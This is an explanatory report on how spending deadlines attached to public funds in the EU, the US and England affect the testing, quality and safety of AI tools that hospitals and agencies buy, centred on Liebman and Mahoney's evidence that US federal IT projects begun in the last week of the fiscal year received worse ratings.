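# How spending deadlines on public AI funds affect the quality and safety of what is deployed

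## Public money with an end date, and how it buys AI

Governments pay hospitals, schools, town halls and ministries to adopt artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from data to do tasks such as reading X-rays, sorting applications or drafting letters. Much of this money carries a spending deadline, after which the recipient can no longer use it. Treasuries set deadlines because they need to know what they will owe each year and want projects to begin. But a hospital that buys an AI tool has a lot of slow checking to do before anyone should rely on it, and the deadline doesn't move if the checking overruns. Critics of spending deadlines fear that buyers then cut the checking short. Few researchers have studied this problem in AI spending. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of spending, such as year-end government contracts, EU regional grants and the US subsidies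 that brought electronic records into hospitals after 2009.

### From allocation to payment

EU money that ends up in a hospital's AI system starts as part of an allocation, the share of a long-term budget that a country or region may use. For the structural funds, the EU's grants for regional development, jobs and training, the governing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets aside about €330 billion in 2018 prices for 2021 to 2027.

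An allocation only permits spending, and each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, reserves part of it for each regional or national programme. The EU sets separate yearly limits on how much it may promise and how much it may pay out, according to the Commission's *The standard annual budget procedure*. The regional authority then picks projects and signs a grant agreement with the hospital, which runs a tender and signs a contract with a supplier. These signatures are the commitment, a binding promise to pay. The supplier installs the system and invoices the hospital, which pays. National authorities gather such invoices into a payment claim, and the money counts as paid only when the Commission reimburses the EU's share.

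The word "commitment" has more than one meaning. EU accountants also use it for the Commission's yearly reservation of funds, which comes before any hospital has signed anything. US agencies use it for an internal earmark and call the binding step an "obligation", according to the budget glossary of GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Years can pass between committing public money and paying it. The EU's *Questions and answers on the agreement on the 2026 EU annual budget* gives the example of a bridge, for which the EU commits its whole contribution in one year and pays the bills over the following years as the builders work. The Commission calls the gap *reste à liquider* and calculates it as commitments minus payments minus decommitments, which are sums the Commission withdraws because a programme has not claimed them in time. The Commission considers the gap natural for a budget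 that pays for long-term investments, not a sign of weakness.

Absorption is the share of allocated money that recipients have drawn down. Belga News Agency's *Belgium absorbs EU grants too slowly, says European Court of Auditors* reported that Belgium had absorbed 61% of its funds from the EU budget that ended in 2020, leaving €1.16 billion undrawn. Across all member states, about a third was undrawn, some €160 billion. Annemie Turtelboom, the Belgian member of the European Court of Auditors (the EU's external auditor), called this bad budget management: "The slower the money flows into the economy, the worse." Officials who expect similar criticism of their own region have a reason to spend quickly apart from the legal deadline.

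How fast a region can spend depends on its absorption capacity, meaning the staff, skills, projects and suppliers it needs to spend money well within a given time. A county with two procurement officers and no finished project plans has little absorption capacity, even if its grant is large.

### Three kinds of deadline

Spending deadlines differ in what has to happen before the date passes.

With an expiring budget, the buyer must commit the money before the budget year ends, or it returns to the treasury. Some governments allow rollover, which lets buyers carry unspent money into the next budget period. The EU allows it for its own yearly budget only exceptionally and under very strict conditions, according to the European Commission's budget glossary (2019). In the United States, an agency whose one-year money has expired cannot sign new contracts with it, but has five more years to pay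 the bills on contracts it signed in time. After that, the Treasury takes back whatever remains. According to GAO's glossary, an agency that cancels a contract before the year ends may use the money for another purchase, but after that it generally may not. A manager who discovers in month fourteen that an AI tool does not work therefore has less reason to cancel than one who discovers it in month eight.

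The recipient of a multi-year grant must spend the money and claim it back by a set date. Under the EU's "N+3" rule for its structural funds, the Commission withdraws any part of the money reserved for year N that a programme has not covered with claims by the end of the third year after it. As Interact's *Decommitment* explains to programme managers, the money reserved for 2022 had to be used by the end of 2025. Advances from the Commission count towards the total, so programmes need somewhat less in claims to reach it. The Commission's stated purpose is financial discipline, and a yearly test does spread the pressure to spend over the whole period, whereas a single deadline would concentrate it at the end.

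The regulation on EUR-Lex excuses a programme from withdrawal of funds when a legal proceeding or appeal has suspended a project, or when *force majeure*, an event beyond the authorities' control, has seriously disrupted the programme. Neither exception covers a hospital that holds back an AI tool because it failed a local test. The programme still has some slack because the Commission adds up the claims of all its projects, so a fast road scheme can make up for a slow hospital. The deadline binds the Commission and the programme, but programme managers can pass it on to a single hospital. Interact notes that they can cut a slow project's budget and give the money to a new one, and the rules in Interreg Baltic Sea Region's *N.3 De commitment of the Programme funding* require each project to request payments at least as large as its own spending plan foresaw.

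With milestone funding, the funder pays when the recipient completes an agreed step, whatever the step cost. The EU's recovery fund pays member states this way. *RRF traceability and transparency* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) puts the fund at €577 billion and gives its end date as August 2026. The recipient needs proof of completion by the final date, for example evidence that a tool is running in twenty clinics. Without that proof, the funder does not pay, even if the recipient has already spent money on the work.

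If a supplier delivers an AI tool six months late, a hospital with an expiring budget keeps the money as long as it signed the contract in time. Under N+3, the late invoices may miss the claim date, and the programme must then find other spending to make up the difference. Under milestone funding, the payment itself is at risk. Each deadline therefore puts pressure on a different part of the work. An expiring budget limits the time for choosing a tool and running the tender, which come before the contract is signed. Milestone funding leaves time for those steps if planning started early, but limits the time for installation and launch. N+3 puts pressure on every step up to the invoice, but less on any one project.

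### Funds that run against a date

The largest current American example mixes these types. The Rural Health Transformation Program will give US states $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year from fiscal year 2026, according to CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs the public health insurance programs. Half of the money is split equally among states with approved plans, which comes to $100 million a year each if all fifty qualify. One of the program's five goals, to spread innovative technologies and digital health tools among rural clinics, is broad enough to include AI, though the program is not an AI fund.

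Under its rules, a state may sign contracts only while the budget period for that money is open, according to CMS (2026), and must finish spending by the end of the following fiscal year. The State of Alaska told would-be suppliers, as an example, that money from fiscal 2026 lasts until 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. CMS gives any money a state has not used by then to other states. Anything still left on 1 October 2032 returns to the Treasury, according to a summary by United States of Care (2025), a health policy non-profit. Losing money to other states is harder to explain to voters than returning it to the Treasury would be.

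The EU's structural funds for 2021 to 2027 can be spent until the end of 2029. Under changes described by the Council of the EU, programmes that move at least 15% of their money to new priorities, including defence, housing and water, have until 31 December 2030. Several of the regulation's numbered spending categories could include an AI project, such as those for digitising small firms, online government services, e-health and digital tools in health care. The original list has no category for AI itself, so researchers cannot identify AI projects in the accounts by their code, which is one reason direct evidence is so scarce.

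Funds that pay for AI alone tend to be much smaller and easier to track. NHS England's AI Diagnostic Fund, for instance, gives £21 million to 12 hospital networks for tools that help read scans and X-rays.

### What a responsible deployment involves

A deployment is the whole process of putting an AI system into real use, from the contract through launch to monitoring. The table follows a hospital that buys a tool for reading chest X-rays. For each step, the last column lists what the hospital could show a funder if the deadline fell just after it.

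| Step | What the hospital does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the use | Decides which task needs help, and whether AI is the right help | A paragraph in the funding bid |
| Tender | Compares suppliers and signs with one | A signed contract |
| Testing on local data | Runs the tool on its own past X-rays and counts the mistakes | A test report, if it wrote one |
| IT integration | Connects the tool to scanners, patient records and log-ins | A working installation |
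| Risk and data-protection assessment | Works out who could come to harm, and whether it may lawfully use the patient data | A completed form |
| Staff training | Teaches radiologists when to overrule the tool | An attendance list |
| Launch | Switches the tool on for real patients | A start date |
| Monitoring | Tracks errors and use, and switches the tool off if it must | Nothing yet |

The order varies in practice, and careful buyers go back a step when something fails. Outsiders most often underrate local testing. An AI system learns patterns from its developer's data, but another hospital has different scanners, older or younger patients, and its own ways of taking and labelling images. Good results in the developer's own trial therefore do not guarantee that the tool will work well elsewhere. Testing also takes time, which extra money cannot easily shorten, because somebody has to collect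 the images, establish the correct diagnosis for each and obtain permission to use them.

The European Court of Auditors' *ECA 2024 annual report* defines an output as something a project produces, such as a training course or a road, and a result as its immediate effect, such as the better job prospects of the people who took the course. For the hospital, the installed tool is an output, and a lung cancer that doctors find sooner is a result. The contract, the installation and the launch are dated outputs, and a funder can verify each in an afternoon. The structural funds regulation defines a milestone as an intermediate value of an *output* indicator, so a programme's interim milestones count things delivered.

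The other steps leave much less evidence. A completed risk form shows only that somebody filled it in. A training attendance list is a little better, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists learned to disagree with the machine. If a project manager short of time cuts local testing from eight weeks to one, the contract, invoice and launch date all stay the same. Monitoring has the further problem that most of it takes place after the money has run out.

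None of this proves that hospitals skip the less visible steps. Doctors worry about their patients, regulators and data-protection law impose duties, and a hospital that expects to use a tool for ten years has good reason to test it. A funder can also make these steps visible by adding a stage gate, a check that a project must pass before it receives more money or goes live. If the gate comes after local testing, the hospital needs the test report to be paid. Such checks are together called oversight, which includes testing, risk assessment, human review of the system's outputs, monitoring and outside audit.

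### Measuring quality and safety

A deployment has quality if the system does the job the buyer bought it for, at a reasonable price, and people keep using it. It is safe if it does not injure, wrong or expose anyone, and if somebody would notice and step in if it began to. A system that speeds up most diagnoses can still be unsafe if it regularly fails one group of patients, and a safe system can be worthless, for example because nobody uses it.

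Researchers who compare many projects often start from ratings, which are scores that officials or outside experts give a project for cost, timeliness and performance. Ratings exist for large numbers of projects, which makes statistical work possible. But they are opinions, and the rater may work for the agency that runs the project.

Audits often check whether spending followed the rules rather than whether it achieved its aims. The European Court of Auditors defines a compliance audit as one that determines whether an activity follows the applicable rules and the terms of its contracts. Auditors then estimate a level of error, the part of the spending that broke those rules. If a hospital follows every rule when it buys a tool, its level of error will be zero even if no radiologist wants the tool. The Court uses a separate term, performance, for how well a project met its objectives and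 whether it gave value for money.

If the supplier hands over the logs, it is simple to measure what share of eligible X-rays passes through the tool after launch and whether that share holds up after a year. Heavy use doesn't prove quality, since staff may be unable to avoid the tool, but a collapse in use is a bad sign for almost any system.

Testers of a diagnostic tool count the sick patients it misses and the healthy ones it flags. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a cancer, a tool that catches 90% of cancers misses 10 patients. If it catches only 80% on the hospital's own images, it misses 20, which doubles the number of people sent home with an undetected tumour. If it also raises a false alarm on one healthy patient in ten, it flags 990 people who have no cancer, each of whom needs a doctor's time and perhaps another scan. The hospital could not learn any of this from the contract or the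 launch date, and a test on 300 of its own images, with perhaps three cancers among them, would be too small to tell 80% from 90%.

Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to observe. It includes late diagnoses, benefits that an automated system stopped by mistake, and leaked medical files. Investigators often find it years later, in incident reports, complaints, court cases and death records, and must then work out whether the software, the staff or the illness caused it. Incident reports are also biased, because an organisation that skips monitoring will record fewer errors than one that looks for them. A short list of incidents after a hurried launch may therefore reflect only a lack of monitoring. A fair comparison of rushed and unhurried deployments needs data that the deploying organisation did not produce itself, such as patient records, an independent audit or the researchers'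 own tests.

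## Four views of what spending deadlines do

Officials, auditors and economists mostly agree that a spending deadline makes public bodies spend sooner. They disagree about what harm the haste does and how to reduce it. Four views recur among them. Apart from the evaluators of AI in English hospitals, few of the people who hold these views were thinking of AI.

### Money about to be lost

On the deadline view, officials accept weaker projects at the end of a budget year because they lose any money they don't spend. In the middle of the year, money spent on a weak project can't go to a better one, but by the last week few alternatives remain. Suppose a hospital department has £100,000 left, and the best thing it can still buy in time is software worth £60,000 to it. If the department spends it all on the software, taxpayers lose £40,000, but the department gains £60,000 because it would otherwise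 get nothing.

The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney add that an agency that returns money may have its budget cut the next year, because Congress may take the unspent money as a sign that the budget was too large (summarised in Chicago Booth Review, 2013). Agencies therefore spend what is left, whether or not the spending is justified. Liebman and Mahoney found a surge of US federal contracts in the last week of the fiscal year, and lower ratings for the IT projects that agencies bought then.

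Henri Grethen, a member of the European Court of Auditors, described a similar sequence in EU regional funds in the Court's *Using Cohesion funds money should not become an end in itself* (2018). The EU adopts the rules late, so programmes start late and much of the money is still unspent near the end. Officials then hurry and think less about value for money. "Making use of the money becomes an end in itself," he said. To spend more of their allocations, governments had revised programmes, split projects into phases and used EU money for projects that national budgets were already paying for, which added no new projects.

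Fear of public criticism also affects officials' choices. *The Role of Administrative Capacity for an Effective Implementation* (Bachtrögler-Unger, 2024), a review of research on EU regional funds, cites a comparison of the Italian regions of Calabria and Emilia-Romagna. Authorities there feared that the public would see a decommitment as a political failure, which made short-term fixes more attractive than slower improvements.

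A deadline may also change what officials look for. Some EU governments objected to the N+2 rule, which gives programmes a year less to claim their money than N+3 does, because they expected it to cause trouble with large, valuable projects and make project selection less strategic. The economist Benoit Dicharry, who quotes this objection, writes that "one drawback of spending faster might be spending worse". In a hospital, the same bias would favour a ready-made licence over a tool that needs a year of data work, even if the tool would help more patients.

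GAO's *Budget Issues* (2017) accepts that a "use-it or lose-it" mentality can set in, but warns against treating every year-end surge as waste. Congress had passed temporary budgets in all but four of the previous 40 years. Managers who don't know how much they will get spend less in the early months and make the postponed purchases near the end of the year. The law also requires an agency to have a genuine need for what it buys. GAO's explanation accounts for the surge better than for the lower ratings, though a manager who has waited nine months for a budget may well have to plan in a hurry too.

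### Too few people, too few ready projects

People who hold the capacity view think the backlog blamed on deadlines comes from a shortage of skilled staff. An authority must find projects, write tenders, judge bids, obtain permits and check what suppliers deliver. If it lacks people who can do this, it has few projects ready when the money arrives, so it starts late. An extra year would not add staff or skills, and it would increase the workload, because the next programme's money starts to arrive while the authority is still spending the last. Grethen's auditors observed this overlap between successive EU programmes.

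Bachtrögler-Unger calls administrative capacity "an important bottleneck". Many of the studies she reviews find that better-run regions use more of their EU money, and several attribute weak administration elsewhere to low pay, heavy workloads and high staff turnover. She adds that programmes were slow to spend the money that the EU had set aside for improving administration, and she thinks the most likely reason is that they lacked the resources to use it.

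Poor planning has much the same effect as a shortage of staff. When countries fell behind with the EU recovery fund, national officials often blamed the rules on tenders and on subsidies to companies. The European Court of Auditors' *Absorption of funds from the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2024) notes that neither set of rules was new, and that governments had underestimated how long it would take to follow them.

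For AI, the best statement of this view is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of England's AI Diagnostic Fund. Hospitals needed radiologists, IT staff, lawyers and procurement specialists at the same time, and some members of the panels that chose the tools doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Dedicated project managers made an important difference. Pressure on services was the reason for buying AI quickly, but it also left staff little time to prepare, especially in winter. The evaluation recommends "sufficient time and capacity", which implies that staff alone would not have been enough.

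The OECD's *Beneficiary capacity building as a strategic lever for Cohesion Policy* applies the argument to the organisations that receive grants, as well as the authorities that hand them out. This matters for AI because the recipient, such as a hospital or school, has to test the tool.

The capacity view is weak in one respect: when an office spends badly, it is always possible to say afterward that it lacked capacity. Researchers try to avoid this by measuring capacity separately, but often they have only broad indicators of government effectiveness, from which it is hard to tell whether a given hospital has anyone who can test an algorithm.

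### Why funders want a date

The European Commission ran the recovery fund with a fixed end date and defends the choice. The deadlines provided "a strong incentive to swiftly implement" reforms and investments, according to its *Implementation of the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2025). A reform or a new computer system takes effort now and brings benefits later, and every office has more urgent things to do. Without a deadline, each office can put the work off without consequences for itself, while the public goes without the benefits.

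Idle money can also be expensive. The European Commission's *NextGenerationEU* (2025) explains that the Commission borrowed for the recovery fund based on when countries expected to claim. When the claims came late, the borrowed cash piled up, and in 2025 it began to cost the EU budget money. The document also argues for fast stimulus, noting that public investment in the EU fell sharply in earlier crises but held up after the pandemic, partly thanks to the fund. This is a good reason to hurry money meant to support a weak economy, but a much poorer reason to hurry a grant meant to improve diagnosis.

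A deadline can protect quality if it comes early enough. The European Court of Auditors, which also criticises rushed spending, holds that timely spending prevents bottlenecks at the end and so lowers the risk of waste and rule-breaking. Liebman and Mahoney concede that if agencies could keep unspent money, staff might procrastinate and Congress would have less control over spending, but they think the risk is worth taking. American law also generally bars agencies from refusing to spend money that Congress has approved for them.

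Health services have a further reason to hurry because patients are waiting. NHS England set up its AI fund to speed up deployment, and hoped the tools might help meet an unmet need for faster reading of chest X-rays, according to *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan for the fund's evaluation. If a tool would lead to earlier diagnosis for five patients a month, six months of extra testing would delay diagnosis for thirty. But nobody knows how many patients a tool would help, if any, until it has been tested on local patients. The argument for haste is therefore strongest for tools that have already worked well in similar hospitals.

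### What the money pays for

Others think the date gets too much attention. In the design view, recipients work towards whatever releases the money, such as a signature or a launch. Once the funder has paid, they have less reason to finish unless the funder can take the money back. If so, changing the date without changing the payment terms would move the rush to another month.

Critics of the recovery fund object that its rules do not let the Commission recover money for a completed step if the country never finishes the whole measure. The European Court of Auditors regards this as a risk. In principle, a government could collect money for signing contracts for a hospital system that never runs. The auditors also found that the size of a payment did not necessarily match the number or importance of the steps it paid for.

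Dell'Omodarme (2026) reports in *Recovery* that the argument resumed in May 2026. Ivana Maletić, the auditor responsible for a new report on the fund, complained that citizens could not see who received the money or "how much is actually being spent". The Commission answered that tying payments to agreed objectives "has proven effective" and that it had no legal basis to demand figures on actual costs.

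The design view also covers unspent money. Liebman and Mahoney propose letting agencies roll it over, as the US Department of Justice has been able to do with part of its IT money since 1992. They say Congress should promise not to take the saved money or cut later budgets because of it. Without such promises, they expect agencies to turn the option down.

Payment terms can influence which projects are chosen as well as when they are done. In Alaska, more than 200 local governments, hospitals and other bodies competed for $272 million from the Rural Health Transformation Program. A lawmaker there said the program's design "is almost directing us to AI" (GovTech, *Do Alaska Rural Health Transformation Funds Point to AI?*, 2026). Federal officials also closely control where and how states spend this money, and threaten to take money back through clawbacks (Tribble and Zionts, *Backed by Threat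 of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip*, 2026). That threat discourages recipients from taking the money and abandoning the project. But if cancelling means repaying, it also gives a hospital a reason to keep a tool that has failed.

Political bargaining can also weaken well-designed rules. *Conditionalities and the performance of European Structural Funds* compares three conditions that the EU attached to its grants between 2000 and 2013: decommitment (withdrawal) of unclaimed money, a reserve tied to programmes' performance, and fixed shares of funding for chosen purposes. Some worked better than others, partly because governments could more easily bargain some of them away when negotiating the rules.

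### Where the views fit together

The deadline view and the capacity view often describe the same shortage. Suppose a hospital needs 600 hours of staff time to check an AI tool, and two people can each spare ten hours a week. The checks will take 30 weeks. If the grant allows only 20, the hospital could finish them with either a ten-week extension or a third person working the same hours, and the sensible choice is whichever costs less.

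Adding staff does not speed up all work. Ramsay and colleagues found that some hospital committees met rarely, so projects waited for approval. A later deadline would have helped there, but more project staff would not have helped much. In a hospital where nobody can judge an AI tool's error rate, hiring someone who can would help more than a later deadline. Bachtrögler-Unger cites a study of 173 European regions which suggests that short deadlines and a lack of skilled staff also make each other worse. In that study, the regions with weaker administrations were the ones that had to trade good outcomes against getting the money spent.

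Funders' own delays use up part of the time recipients have to spend the money. Grethen's auditors asked for a legislative timetable that would let programmes begin on time, not for a later end date. Something similar happened in the United States in 2026. *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026) reported that states rushed to win and begin spending their first year of rural health money, then learned that the federal office needed longer to allocate the second. A state that learns late what it will get has less time to choose and test systems, whatever the official closing date.

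The people involved also don't keep to one view. Liebman and Mahoney blame the deadline and propose a change of design. The Commission defends its dates but admits that some countries still lack administrative capacity, and in 2025 it urged governments to drop any measure they could not finish in time. Nobody in the debate defends spending for its own sake. In 2018 all the national delegations agreed in draft conclusions that absorption cannot be an aim in itself, according to the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 17/2018 by the European Court of Auditors* (2018).

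### Where they part

The table lists five disputed points and what each view predicts about them. Few of the people named above have made explicit predictions about AI, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Disputed point | Deadline view | Capacity view | Case for deadlines | Design view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deadline itself lower quality? | Yes. The same buyer chooses worse near the date, and rollover helps | Mainly where staff are short. More time alone changes little | No, or by less than delay would cost | It depends on what is due on the date and who keeps unspent money |
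| Does capacity matter more? | No. Well-staffed offices also buy worse near the date | Yes. Under the same deadline, strong offices buy well and weak ones badly | In part, but a date pushes weak offices to plan and hire | Less than payment terms, since skilled staff also work towards whatever releases the money |
| Does paying for milestones protect quality? | Not if the final date is fixed. Recipients cut corners to reach it | Only if the recipient can do the work behind the milestone | Yes. The funder pays only for delivery | Only if the milestone is a check or a result, and the funder can recover money |
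| Do rushed systems cause harm? | Yes. Errors rise as testing time falls | Yes, where nobody can test or monitor them | Some do, but waiting harms more people | Yes, where the launch earns the money and nothing depends on what follows |
| Does AI behave like other purchases? | Like them or worse, because testing is easy to cut | Worse, because people with AI skills are scarcer | Like other useful technology, which offices postpone without a date | Like them, though a working AI tool is harder to define in a contract than a finished road |

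Timing alone is weak evidence that a deadline caused a poor contract. An agency may sign one in the last week because it was in a hurry, or because the project was poor from the start and nobody wanted to approve it earlier. A better test compares similar purchases by agencies that can keep unspent money and agencies that cannot, which is why the Justice Department's exception is so important to Liebman and Mahoney's study. Motives are even harder to establish. Testimony published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes stories about year-end surges as widespread, and evidence about the surges and their motives as much scarcer.

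The evidence on capacity comes largely from comparing regions, and well-run regions tend to be good at several things at once, which makes the effect of capacity hard to isolate. Santos, Conte and Molica (2025), in *Financial Absorption of Cohesion Policy Funds*, also point out that most studies count only what a region has spent by the end of the period. Two regions that both reach 95% look the same on this measure, even if one spent steadily for seven years and the other spent half its money in the last eighteen months, so it can't be used to tell whether the rush did damage.

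In their dispute over milestones, the Commission and the auditors are partly talking about different things. The Commission checks whether a country has completed an agreed step, and the auditors accept that it does this adequately. The auditors want to know what the step led to, and they found very little public information about that. The deadline for the last steps passed on 31 August 2026 (Eunews, 2026), so outsiders have had only a few months to examine the results.

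Whether a rushed tool harms anyone depends partly on how staff use it. In the English hospitals that Ramsay and colleagues studied, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before they looked at the AI's. This limits the harm a bad tool can do. It also limits the time a good tool can save, except where the tool moves urgent scans up the queue. Comparing rushed launches with slow ones means counting both the patients harmed by a faulty tool and those who waited longer because a sound tool came late. The second group is even harder to identify than the first, because nobody files an incident report when a tool is late.

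How far the older evidence applies to AI depends on the last point. Ramsay and colleagues found that AI ran into much the same obstacles as other innovations in health care, but it was also new to regulators and hospitals, and there was little guidance, which added uncertainty at every stage. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, written from a large UK teaching hospital, argues that using AI in routine care requires substantial institutional change, well beyond adopting the technology. National officials told the European Court of Auditors that innovative projects fitted the recovery fund's timetable badly because they are harder to plan and more likely to hit obstacles.

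If that is right, AI grants with short deadlines should go to well-proven tools. But *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist* (Tribble, 2026) describes states putting money from the American rural fund into untested companies, and *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) found little evidence on whether health AI improves care in the places about to receive it. The evidence on medical AI is also concentrated in one specialty. As of April 2026, nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI devices with US regulatory approval were for radiology. A benefits office or school buying AI against a deadline has far less experience to draw on.

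## Does an expiring budget lower the quality of what is bought?

The best tests come from government computer systems and courses for the unemployed, not from AI. The fullest one covers large US federal IT projects, which go through many of the same steps as an AI deployment. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) predicts how a sensible agency behaves when its money expires and checks those predictions against federal contracts.

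### Why a careful agency holds money back

The agency in the model wants to spend its budget well, but it doesn't know at the start of the year what needs will arise later, such as a flu outbreak or a change in military strategy. Each extra dollar it spends in a given period also buys a little less than the one before, because the agency does its most useful projects first and because a fixed number of contracting staff have less time for each contract when there are many. The agency therefore keeps a reserve. If no emergency comes, the reserve is worth nothing to the agency unless it spends it, so in the last weeks it funds projects it would have rejected in spring.

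The value of spending an amount x in one half of the year is αv(x), where v rises with x, but more and more slowly, and α stands for how pressing the needs turn out to be. When the agency decides how much to spend in the first half, it knows α₁ but not α₂. It chooses x₁ to maximize α₁v(x₁) plus the expected value of α₂v(x₂), and x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed the budget. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when α₂v′(x₂), the benefit of the last dollar, is smaller than λ, what it costs society to provide that dollar. Under these assumptions, spending jumps at the end of the year and its average quality falls.

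Suppose a ministry has a budget of 100. In the second half of the year it will need either 30 or 70, with equal chance, and it can't risk coming up short, so it spends 30 in the first half and holds back 70. If it needs 70, it spends the whole reserve as planned. If it needs only 30, it has 40 left in the last weeks, and the best projects it can still find return 0.6 in benefits per unit spent. It buys them anyway, because 24 in benefits is better than none. Taxpayers lose 16 in half of all years, an average of 8 a year, or 8% of the budget.

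If the ministry can roll the 40 over, it starts the next year with 140. It can hold back 70 as before and have 70 for the first half instead of 30. If it spends the extra 40 on postponed projects worth 1 per unit, it gets 40 worth of benefit and the loss disappears. But the ministry will save only if it trusts the people who set its budget. If they cut next year's budget by 40, it would have done better to spend the money before the deadline and get 24 worth of benefit. Letting it keep half the savings isn't enough either, because 20 is still less than 24. On these numbers, the ministry needs to believe it has at least a 60% chance of keeping the whole sum.

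The ministry in the example may buy its last projects with perfect care, and they are poor value only because it needed them less. Overworked contracting staff are a separate cause of bad year-end purchases. This cause is more worrying for AI, because a hospital tool that nobody had time to test may hurt a patient, which is worse than wasting money on a tool the hospital hardly needs.

### The last week of September

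The US budget year ends on 30 September. Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion, and found that agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the budget year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The share was 20.4% at the State Department and 3.6% at the Transportation Department.

The rush was greatest for things a buyer can order at almost any time. In the last week of the fiscal year, agencies committed 28.6% of their money for new buildings and 14.9% of their money for computer equipment. They committed 0.7% of their fuel money that week, because the law doesn't let an agency use this year's money to stock up for the next.

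A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a phone call at 9pm every 30 September. The budget year had just ended in the East, and the caller asked whether he could use some money in the three hours left in his time zone. The contract data fit his story, as spending on contracts under $100,000 on the last day of the year was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone, relative to the East. Larger contracts, which face more oversight, showed no such jump. Presumably a review that takes days can't be finished in an evening, so the late money went to contracts that needed less review.

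A surge in spending doesn't prove that the purchases were bad. Large contracts take weeks or months to prepare, and a well-run office can have them ready in case money becomes available. Liebman and Mahoney therefore needed to measure how the projects turned out.

### How much worse the late projects were

They found one on the IT Dashboard, a public website that tracks the federal government's major IT projects. In March 2010 it had usable ratings for 686 projects with planned spending of $130 billion. Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, based on its cost, its delays and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer (CIO), the official in charge of its IT. A project counted as a year-end project if the agency signed its first contract in the last seven days of September.

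Projects rated below 4 accounted for 48.7% of the money in year-end projects, compared with 8.6% for projects from the rest of the year. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that starting a project in the last week multiplied the odds of a worse rating by between 2.2 and 5.6. Odds differ from probabilities. If 10 in 100 ordinary projects do badly, the odds are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 2.2 means that about 20 in 100 do badly, and multiplying them by 5.6 means that about 38 in 100 do. Their abstract describes the figures as the likelihood of a rating below the central value, but the regressions estimate the odds of a worse rating anywhere on the scale.

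The estimate depends a good deal on how much weight the largest projects get, as the following versions from the 2013 paper show.

| Comparison of last-week projects with the rest | Odds of a worse rating |
|---|---|
| Weighted by spending, no adjustments | 3.8 times as high |
| Adjusted for the year the project began | 2.2 times |
| Adjusted for year and agency | 3.3 times |
| Adjusted for year, agency and type of project | 5.6 times |
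| Same adjustments, no project weighted above $1 billion | 2.7 times |
| Same adjustments, every project counts equally | 1.8 times |
| Same adjustments, only projects under $62 million | 1.7 times |

The last figure is the most relevant to AI, since few hospitals or councils buy systems for more than $62 million. It is also too imprecise to rule out no effect. Counting projects instead of dollars weakens the evidence further. About 95 projects began in the last week, and 10.6% of them had ratings below 4, against 5.7% of the others. That is about ten projects instead of the expected five or six. The large dollar figures come from a few very expensive projects that began in the last week and went badly.

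The revised journal version, Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), again reports the 4.9-fold jump in spending and substantially lower ratings. *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that the odds of a lower score rise by at least 2.3 times. It also reports that 25.79% of last-week projects had the lowest ratings, against 3.04% of other projects. These percentages match the 2013 paper's shares of spending, whereas its shares by number of projects were 8.5% and 2.9%.

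### A deadline effect, or different projects?

Differences in what agencies buy in September don't seem to explain the lower ratings of projects begun then. If agencies left routine upgrades until last, and those upgrades got lower ratings, the gap should shrink when similar projects are compared. But when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects that began in the same year, at the same agency, in the same field and at the same stage of development, the gap grew from 3.8 times to 5.6 times. The comparison covers only what the Dashboard lists about a project, so it can't rule out that officials put off signing contracts for projects they knew were weak.

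The same pattern could appear if the people who write the worst contracts are also the last to finish them. Rollover would then be useless, because they would write the same bad contracts in some other month. Liebman and Mahoney tested this by comparing projects from the same contracting office, which had about four specialists on average. They could identify the office for only 41% of the projects. Among these, projects from the last week still scored about one point lower on the ten-point scale than the same office's other projects. The difference was statistically significant when each project counted equally, but not when they weighted projects by spending.

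CIOs might also rate a project lower because they remember that it began in a rush. If so, CIOs who were there at the time should give harsher ratings than those who arrived later. But the gap was similar whether or not the CIO had served at the agency for more than three years.

The Dashboard also lists only projects that are still running, so it may omit failed September projects that agencies cancelled and successful March projects that were finished. Both omissions would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. When the authors corrected for this statistically, the drop grew from 1.0 to 1.6 points, but the new estimate was too noisy to distinguish from the original.

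The contracts show some signs of haste. In the last week, the share of spending on competitive tenders that drew a single bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. Contracts that repay a supplier's costs, which often need extra layers of approval, became rarer. Agencies used slightly more contracts that pay by the hour, which suit a buyer who has no time to specify exactly what it wants. Liebman and Mahoney can't determine how much of the drop in ratings comes from hurried contracting and how much from weak projects that agencies had kept in reserve. The difference matters to buyers because preparing a tender early can reduce the hurry but can't make an unneeded system useful.

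### What a rating is worth

Almost the whole drop comes from the CIOs' judgements. Last-week projects did not do worse than others on cost or delay by a statistically significant margin. The authors respond that agencies can reset a project's targets after missing them, so a project in trouble may appear to be on schedule. That's plausible, but the main result still depends on the opinions of a few dozen officials.

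The officials have some reason to rate projects accurately, because suppliers will complain about unfairly low scores and a high score is embarrassing if the project later collapses. Even so, *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018) reports that GAO examined 25 Defense Department IT programs in 2016 and found that the CIO's rating understated the risk in 19 of them. The comparison between September and the rest of the year is still valid if CIOs are equally generous to all projects, but nobody knows whether they are.

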